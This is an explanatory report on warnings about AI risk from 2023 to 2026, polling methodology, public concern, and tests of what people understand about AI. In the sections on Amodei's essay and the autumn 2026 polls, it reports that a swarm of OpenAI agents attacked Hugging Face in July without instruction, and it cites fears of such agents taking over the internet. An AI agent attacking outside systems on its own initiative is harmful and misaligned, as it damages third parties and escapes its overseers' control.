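# Public communication about AI risk and its effect on engagement with governance

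## What the warnings say and what counts as engagement

Public communication about AI risk is the statements, books, news reports and campaigns that scientists, campaigners and company heads use to warn the public that artificial intelligence could do serious harm. It grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These people disagree about which dangers to put first and whether talk of human extinction helps or hinders AI governance (the laws, institutions and checks that control how companies build and use AI systems).

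### Terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a typical message about it, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "Superintelligence is arriving" in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual account, AI systems become more capable, humans lose control of them, and they cause an irreversible catastrophe. The best-known warning of this kind, from May 2023, begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

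Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or that people widely expect it to cause soon, such as job loss, fraud, bias and harm to children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on an American sample, including this one about an immediate harm: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

Ordinary people seem to distinguish existential risks from immediate ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a factor analysis, which tests which answers tend to rise and fall together, and found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. A person can still worry about both, and some dangers belong to both groups. For example, an AI system that breaks into computers does harm today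 and might do far more if it were more capable. Some critics nonetheless hold that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a communicator stresses, which can change how much weight people give it. Alarmist framing puts catastrophe or extinction first. "Alarmist" is usually a criticism, but here it describes only the order and emphasis of a message, not whether the warning is correct. If two leaflets asked for the same safety audits, but one opened with the end of humanity and the other with a pensioner who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam, only the first would use alarmist framing.

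### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi starts his history of such statements in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but the laboratories carried on.

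Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, which places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the chief executives of AI companies signed it. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, humans will die out. They want governments to stop the work worldwide.

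The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* the next month. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The statement passed 50,000 signatures early on and later had 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signers include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The demand is sweeping, but the framing is milder than the book's. The organisers list economic obsolescence first among their worries and extinction last.

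*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text about keeping humans in charge of AI, extended that mixture in March 2026. Its endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on the danger of losing control of AI.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement published on 28 July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the field. Senior executives signed too, and the count passed 1,200 within a day or so, as Nolan (2026) reported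 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees did not call for a stop or a pause. They left open when the tools should be used.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement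 that includes authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman had said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", in a podcast that Axios quoted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By 2026, heads of AI companies were among those warning the public. Some had been doing so since the 2023 extinction statement. That statement committed them to nothing specific, but they were now proposing limits on the speed of their own work. Their warnings are harder to interpret because they know the systems better than outsiders do, but also have products to sell and competitors to hold back. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it.

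The people who warn about AI also disagree on a remedy. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yudkowsky and Soares want it stopped. A listener who hears "AI experts warn of catastrophe" learns nothing about this disagreement, which a legislature would have to settle.

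### From exposure to decision

For a warning to change policy by way of the public, several things have to happen, roughly in this order.

| Link | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person meets the warning | Audience figures, recall of a headline |
| Belief | The person thinks the danger is real | Ratings of how likely and how severe it is |
| Concern | The person worries about it | Answers to "How worried are you?" |
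| Salience | The person ranks it high among other issues | A forced choice against, say, prices or health care |
| Policy preference | The person favours a particular measure | Support that survives a statement of the costs |
| Action | The person does something about it | A call to a representative, a vote on the issue |
| Official attention | Lawmakers or regulators take the matter up | Hearings, public statements, bills |
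| Decision | An authority adopts or rejects a measure | A law, a binding order, a recorded vote |

Engagement means observable action on governance: contacting a representative, attending a hearing, voting on the issue or, for a legislator, sponsoring a bill. People who tell a pollster they would do these things are stating an intention, and researchers often have only stated intentions to work with. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, asked people which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their local representative, but did not observe whether anyone did.

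Suppose a nurse hears a radio interview about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, finds the argument convincing and starts to worry. At the next election she still votes on rent and hospital staffing. She tells a pollster that she favours independent safety audits, but she doesn't know who could order one and doesn't write to anyone. The interview achieved exposure, belief and concern, and she has a policy preference, but she has done nothing a politician would notice.

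Losses of this kind multiply. There are five steps between encountering a warning and acting on it, so if half the people at each step moved on to the next, only one in 32 would act. The one-half rate is hypothetical, but whatever the real rates are, a campaign that reports only the size of its audience is reporting the largest number in the series.

There is real evidence of a gap between public concern about AI and the priority people give it. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of respondents in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. According to political research cited in the paper, officials face little public pressure on low-ranked issues,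 and lobbies and institutions mostly determine the outcome. Two of the paper's authors work at the foundation, which argues for campaigns about everyday harms, so the paper's explanation of the gap calls for more caution than the gap itself. A poll taken in 2026 needs to measure both how worried people are about AI and how they rank it against other problems.

The later links can also fail. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, the heads of rival companies voiced support, but President Donald Trump refused a slowdown. The warning had received about as much official attention as a warning can get. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her post also counts as official attention, though a post by one member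 is far short of a vote.

The order can vary. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees addressed the government directly and skipped the steps that involve the public. Events can also serve as warnings. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called recent incidents with AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The sponsors were already engaged, so their statement can't show that the incidents won over anyone new.

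Two further qualities affect how far a person gets, and the nurse had too little of both. Understanding is what people can correctly state or explain about AI, its risks and the available policies, as measured by a test rather than their own estimate. Efficacy is the belief that a proposed remedy would work and that one's own action could help bring it about.

### What people could ask for

A governance option is a specific measure that an authority could adopt. The main ones in the debate are these:

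- Transparency rules oblige developers to publish safety plans, test results or risk assessments.
- Independent audits let outside specialists check a company's claims about its systems.
- Incident reporting obliges companies to tell an authority when a system causes harm or escapes its limits.
- Licensing requires developers to obtain permission before they build or release the most capable systems.
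- Liability lets people who suffer harm claim damages from the companies responsible.
- A pause stops some development for a time, and a prohibition bars it until stated conditions hold.

Amodei's "pacing" falls between audits and a pause. Training continues, but companies spend longer on safeguards and outsiders verify the work. Most of the other options fit either kind of warning. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that if lawmakers adopted audits, liability and transparency rules after a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide, those measures would also build the capacity to deal with catastrophic risks. They concede that lawmakers might only set age limits for chatbots.

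Education options aim at understanding first:

- School curricula teach pupils how AI systems work, where they fail and who makes the rules.
- Adult courses offer similar teaching at work, in libraries or online.
- Citizens' panels bring together residents, whom organisers usually choose by lot, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

School and adult courses teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use, judge and discuss AI systems. A citizens' panel is closer to governance than a course because it also produces advice that officials can accept or reject.

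### Accuracy and effect

A warning's accuracy is separate from its effect on its audience. Technical research, incidents and expert forecasts provide evidence of accuracy, while experiments, polls and legislative records provide evidence of effect. People often confuse the two, as when a campaigner takes a poll showing public concern as proof of the danger, or a critic takes public indifference as proof that there is none.

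On accuracy, the philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the public debate often sets the standard of proof in the wrong place. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price makes this argument in words, but in its simplest expected-loss form, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*, so the threshold falls as the loss grows. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might end the species. In one survey of machine learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent put the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, half a million times higher than that limit.

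The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand action by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but argues that it doesn't apply here, because many leading scientists in the field share the concern and their estimates are far from tiny. This seems right as a reply to people who dismiss the subject. It does less to show how reliable a figure like 5% is, because people who are good at building AI systems may not be good at forecasting their consequences. It also doesn't show whether to choose audits, licences or a pause.

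Price's argument does not imply that the public will respond to extinction warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the existential danger is real but think that campaigns about it fail to mobilise people. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, whom Price criticises, took nearly the opposite view. They called such warnings "fearmongering narratives" and thought them effective enough to draw attention away from real harms. Both positions are coherent, and evidence about how audiences respond would not be enough to show which side is right about the danger.

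Some of the warnings are also easier to check than others. The 2023 statement gives no probability to test. The book's thesis is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, so testing it directly would mean risking the catastrophe it predicts. Amodei gave a timeframe for one of his fears, writing that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Observers will be able to compare that with the state of the technology by September 2027, although the word "could" makes the claim harder to disprove.

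## How to measure public concern about AI risk

Opinion polls provide most of the evidence on whether people believe AI is dangerous, worry about it, rank it above other problems and favour particular rules. Their results can seem to conflict when they give people different options. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported a September 2026 Politico poll in which 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% wanted to stop it. Both figures can be right, because Politico offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, while Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down.

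### Writing and reading a poll

A pollster first decides whom the poll should describe, such as all adults or only likely voters, and then finds some of them to interview. In a probability sample, everyone in that population has a known chance of selection. Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) call random landline and mobile numbers to try to draw such a sample. An opt-in panel, made up of people who signed up to answer surveys online, is cheaper. Pollsters then weight the answers, so that if a sample has too few people without degrees, each of them counts for more. Weighting only corrects for traits the pollster has measured. If people who answer web surveys are also unusually comfortable with technology, a poll on AI could still be wrong after weighting by age, sex and education.

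The wording of a question also matters. In *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll published by the American campaign group Demand Progress, the Bullfinch Group asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users", and 63% said yes. The question includes frightening examples and nothing to balance them. The word "could" also makes the question about possibility, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. A better question would set a time limit and offer answers from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely".

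Survey answers may depend on how the question describes AI. In early 2023 Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. That April the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities thinks Monmouth's phrase may have made people picture hostile machines, but its own survey also offered more possible answers, which could also explain some of the gap.

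Agree-or-disagree questions are a common source of inflated figures because some people agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. They may have meant it, since AI could well do both, but the two percentages don't show which outcome they thought more important. To detect acquiescence, a pollster can give half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 80% of one half agree that Congress should slow AI down and 40% of the other half agree that it should not, the total of 120% shows that some people are agreeing out of habit.

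In a forced choice, respondents pick between two positions. This reduces the tendency to agree with any statement and makes respondents consider a trade-off, but it can hide uncertainty. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, which leaves almost nobody undecided. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, about a third were unsure or gave no answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

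Question order matters because earlier questions influence how people think about later ones. Someone who has just answered five questions about rogue machines will probably sound more worried on the sixth. Pollsters therefore ask general questions first and shuffle the rest. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) randomized the order of topics and showed half the sample the answers in reverse. Shuffling keeps any one item from always benefiting from its position, though it doesn't eliminate the effect of order.

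Finally, a poll's sponsor decides what to ask and what to publish. The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is good evidence that the institute's panel is sound, but not that its questions are fair, because YouGov used identical wording.

A short poll on AI risk might run like this:

1. "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" The respondent answers freely, before any mention of AI.
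2. "Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, or are you not sure?" Half the sample sees "too slowly" first.
3. "In the past month, how often have you worried about AI?"
4. "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years?"
5. "Should the government require safety tests, even if new products arrive a year later, or should companies decide, so that products arrive sooner?"

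### Margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a result might differ from the true figure through the luck of who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A poll's margin of error is largest when the proportion being estimated is one half, at 0.98/√*n* for a sample of *n* people. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in an online opt-in poll in June 2026. The formula gives a margin of about ±3.1 percentage points, but the institute reports ±4.2. The gap comes from weighting, because a sample in which some people count for more than others gives a less precise estimate than its size suggests. Solving the formula for *n* with a margin of 4.2 points gives (0.98/0.042)², so the survey is about as precise as a simple random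 sample of 545 people.

The design effect is the ratio of the actual sample size to this effective sample size, here about 1.85. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68, so its 1,330 respondents give an effective sample size of about 790.

Not every pollster adjusts the margin of error for weighting. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and gave a margin of ±2.7 points. Politico's September poll of Americans also had 2,064 respondents but gave a margin of ±2.2, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The standard formula gives ±2.2 for a sample of that size with no allowance for weighting, so Politico's smaller margin probably doesn't mean its poll was more precise. The formula also assumes random selection, but members of opt-in panels select themselves. Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledges in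 its own poll that a traditional margin does not strictly apply to such a sample.

### How much wording can change

The margin of error also leaves out the effect of question wording, which can be several times larger. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The 78% chose mandatory standards over no regulation, which the question defined as users bearing all the responsibility for illegal activity. Few opponents of strict rules would describe their position that way. The 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models, in a question that offered no alternative.

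Some of that range reflects differences in the policies polled rather than in question wording. The closest thing to a repeated proposal was a formal review before release. Support for it was 68% when the alternative was a less strict approach and 65% when people were asked only whether they supported or opposed it.

The institute's questions on data centres separate the two effects better, because the ban on building one locally had the same wording each time. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and by 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections. Some people may have ranked the ban second, below a regulated data centre but above an unregulated one, so the 19-point drop doesn't mean that people were confused. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems followed the same pattern, falling from 63% when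 the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards. Campaigners on either side could therefore quote the same survey accurately and leave opposite impressions.

The highest figures came from agree/disagree statements. About 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The statement didn't mention what the switch would cost or how it would work, so the figure shows approval of the goal but is weak evidence of support for any law that might achieve it.

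### The polls of autumn 2026

The autumn polls came out amid news of rogue AI agents and of company heads calling for a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported the AP-NORC results, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the results of CBS's own poll. Quinnipiac's fieldwork dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Press reports often paraphrase poll questions, so the question wording below is close but not always exact.

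| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate; 22% very small or none |
| Politico | Same | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
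| CBS News | Published 18 September, US adults | Views on harm from AI and on its pace | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people; most would slow it but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
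| AP-NORC | Autumn, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October, US adults | Could AI get out of control? | 62% say it could |

Politico's headline figure of 63% combines the three higher levels of risk. Without the people who answered "moderate", it falls to 37%. Quinnipiac's 73% likewise includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", and the words "could potentially" make it easy to say yes. Politico also asked people to estimate risk, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* both reported Politico's risk estimates as fear.

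The figures on pace are consistent once the differences in questions and answer options are taken into account. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted to slow down or stop, and most of them preferred slowing down. Politico offered no middle option, so people who wanted a slowdown presumably split between pausing and continuing. AP-NORC's 64% judged the current speed without endorsing any remedy. Reuters/Ipsos asked for an opinion on a slowdown, and many people had none.

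People can also understand a threat to "human survival" in different ways. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so campaigners concerned with loss of control can't count all of the 73% as supporters.

Findings about smaller groups are less reliable. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those over 64. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 59. The institute's figure for young voters comes from 215 people, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), so its margin of error is roughly nine points after weighting. That is too small to explain a 32-point gap. The pollsters more likely disagree because they asked different questions or found respondents in different ways,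 and a campaign that targets an age group should resolve this disagreement first.

### Concern, probability and salience

YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could answer such a question based on how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. It therefore asked about probability and everyday worry separately. Of its 2,444 respondents, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about any negative effects of AI. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

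The levels have probably changed since then, but the reasons for the differences have not. Someone can think a disaster is fairly likely but rarely think about it, while someone else can worry constantly about losing a job to AI but regard extinction as science fiction.

Salience is how high people rank an issue against others, so measuring it requires a question that asks them to compare issues. An open question about the country's most important problem is the hardest test, because respondents have to bring up AI unprompted. Pollsters can also show a list of issues and ask people to choose the top one or two or rank them all. Answers from a list are easier to compare across countries, but they depend on which other issues are listed.

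Asking people to rate each issue separately doesn't measure salience, because they can call everything important. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question also combines two subjects, so someone who cares only about jobs would agree.

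AI ranks much lower when people are asked to compare it with other issues. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country ranking of June 2025, it came below problems such as war and unemployment. A poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, found a similar pattern (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

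Twenty-five percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in 18. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to rank it as a top issue. The phrase "Don't care" in the title overstates the finding, since a voter may care about the risk but see nothing a politician could do about it.

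The poll came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the September warnings, so AI may rank higher now. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. That is a forecast, so it doesn't show whether AI already ranks higher, and respondents may have been predicting what other voters will care about.

### A year of warnings

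In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of respondents said AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a public statement, and Amodei called for a slowdown. The share probably didn't stay flat because people hadn't heard the warnings, at least the most recent ones. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said in September that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

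In a longer series from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in June 2026. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT and overlapped with the first open letters, so the series can't show which of them caused it.

The simplest conclusion is that a year of warnings did little to increase the number of people who think AI could get out of control, though the polls can't rule out a small effect. If each poll has a margin of error of about three points, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a smaller rise could easily go undetected. There is also no comparison group to show whether concern would have fallen without the warnings, as it might if people grow less wary of AI as they use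 it. The total can also stay flat while people change their minds in both directions, which pollsters could detect only by interviewing the same people again.

Other measures did rise. Pew found that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). That share had risen to 53% by September 2026. Quinnipiac describes the September figure as little changed since March 2026, so most of the rise came before the summer's incidents and the September warnings.

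Measuring a trend requires asking the same question each time. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported a May 2023 Quinnipiac poll in which 54% of Americans said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. The 19-point gap between that 54% and the 73% of September 2026 doesn't show that concern rose, because people chose between threat and help in 2023 but rated how concerned they were in 2026. Even with identical wording, a small change could be chance. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September 2026, up from 36% in August, but the margin of error was three points.

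### Other countries

Politico's September poll also covered Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany, with more than 2,000 people in each. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IrtaFax. On average 12% thought it almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Support for a pause ranged from 45% of adults in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, which called this a majority, though "about half" would be accurate. The similarity between European and American opinion is striking because the European Union already has an AI law and the United States has no comparable federal one. People in both places may be reacting more to the same news than to their own rules.

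### Choice experiments

Unlike a poll that asks about one policy at a time, a conjoint experiment can show which parts of a policy people care about. Researchers describe two imaginary policies that differ in several features, ask people to choose one, and repeat this with new combinations. Because the researchers combine the features at random, they can isolate the effect of each one on people's choices.

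Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

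Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks.

Respondents chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much, and respondents slightly preferred government to firms and international to national rules. The 12 points understate the preference for safety in a direct contest, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. If the whole gap came from the other 57%, respondents chose safety over innovation by about 61% to 39% when the two were paired. That is much less lopsided than the 86% who agreed with an off switch, probably because respondents had to give something up.

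The averages hide differences between countries. People in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for safety. The Chinese result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. Public opinion may therefore not push the two leading AI powers towards a treaty.

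Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier also had a stronger preference for safety. They varied the proposals but not how risky AI seemed to each person, so this finding doesn't show that frightening people increases support for safety rules. Some other trait, such as general caution, could explain both attitudes.

The experiment also leaves out most of the options before legislatures. "Government authorities" could mean an audit office, a licensing agency or a ministry that can order a pause. A follow-up could vary the authority's type and powers, along with the cost to taxpayers and the delay to new products. Respondents might then choose between yearly independent audits that delay products by three months and a licence that delays them by a year. Their answers would show how much delay people would accept for stricter control. In a September Quinnipiac University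 Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question didn't give the length of the delay.

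## How to measure what people understand

People can support safety standards for AI without knowing what an auditor would check, and they can fear AI without being able to say how it would hurt anyone. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) models the answers to a German telephone survey from June 2023. About 70% of respondents feared at least somewhat that AI would become uncontrollable, but only 23% had heard of the AI regulation the EU was then preparing. Only 8% said they didn't know whether that regulation was too strict, not strict enough or appropriate, so at least two-thirds of the sample judged a law that was new to them, though the interviewers may have described it first.

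Someone who tells a pollster that AI will "take over" may be picturing a robot army, a hacked power grid or the loss of their own job, and would be recorded as concerned in each case. To find out whether respondents could judge a bill on safety audits, researchers have to ask them questions with right and wrong answers.

### Self-ratings and tests

Most AI literacy scales ask people to rate their own ability. *MAILS*, a short version of the Meta AI Literacy Scale by Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024), has ten statements, including (in translation) "I can assess the advantages and disadvantages of using an AI." People answer from 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers on each topic. Such scales are quick and cheap to use. An earlier review, which Verí (2026) updates in *Beyond AI Literacy*, found that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales published by mid-2024 relied on self-rating. Jones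 reviewed 39 studies of students in higher education and found that few used objective tests.

One way to measure what people understand is to give them a test with right answers. To build the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), Markus, Carolus and Wienrich collected 282 questions, mostly from existing tests and online courses (*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, 2025). They cut these to 107, gave those to 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51. One question asks for a central risk of predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast crime. The right answer is discrimination against suspects because of their origin and status.

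The simplest score is the number of right answers, but that treats easy and hard questions alike. Markus and colleagues also fitted a model in which the probability of a right answer is

*c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates people with higher ability from those with lower ability, and *c* is the chance that someone with very little knowledge guesses right. For a question with the test's average values (*a* = 1.09, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.13), a person of average ability has about a 57% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 78% for someone one unit (roughly one standard deviation) above average and 35% for someone one unit below.

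Self-ratings can't replace tests of understanding, because people who rate themselves highly don't reliably score highly. Markus and colleagues gave the same people both and found a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in test scores. Random error in the two instruments weakens the correlation, but correcting for it with the published reliabilities, 0.77 for the self-rating and 0.83 for the test, only raises the correlation to 0.04/√(0.77 × 0.83), or 0.05.

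AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on twelve questions from two older tests. This is weaker support than it looks, because Markus and colleagues also drew on those tests to build the AICOS. Better evidence is that AICOS scores correlated at 0.42 with scores on a separate quiz on practical computing, and that people with a computer science background scored higher. Both checks suggest that the AICOS measures technical knowledge, but neither involved laws or regulators.

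Verí pooled three comparisons of self-ratings with test scores and got a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three came from one research programme. The largest supplied 77% of the weight, and its reported p-value doesn't fit its correlation and sample size. Without that comparison, the estimate is 0.107, which is still weak and rests on only two comparisons.

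*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 288 Taiwanese teachers, using self-ratings and test questions on the same four topics. Teachers rated themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." In one test question, they had to choose the classroom task that suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming designs for game characters. Verí reports correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so researchers can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a standard amount. Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence, which affects whether people speak up at a public meeting or sign up for a course.

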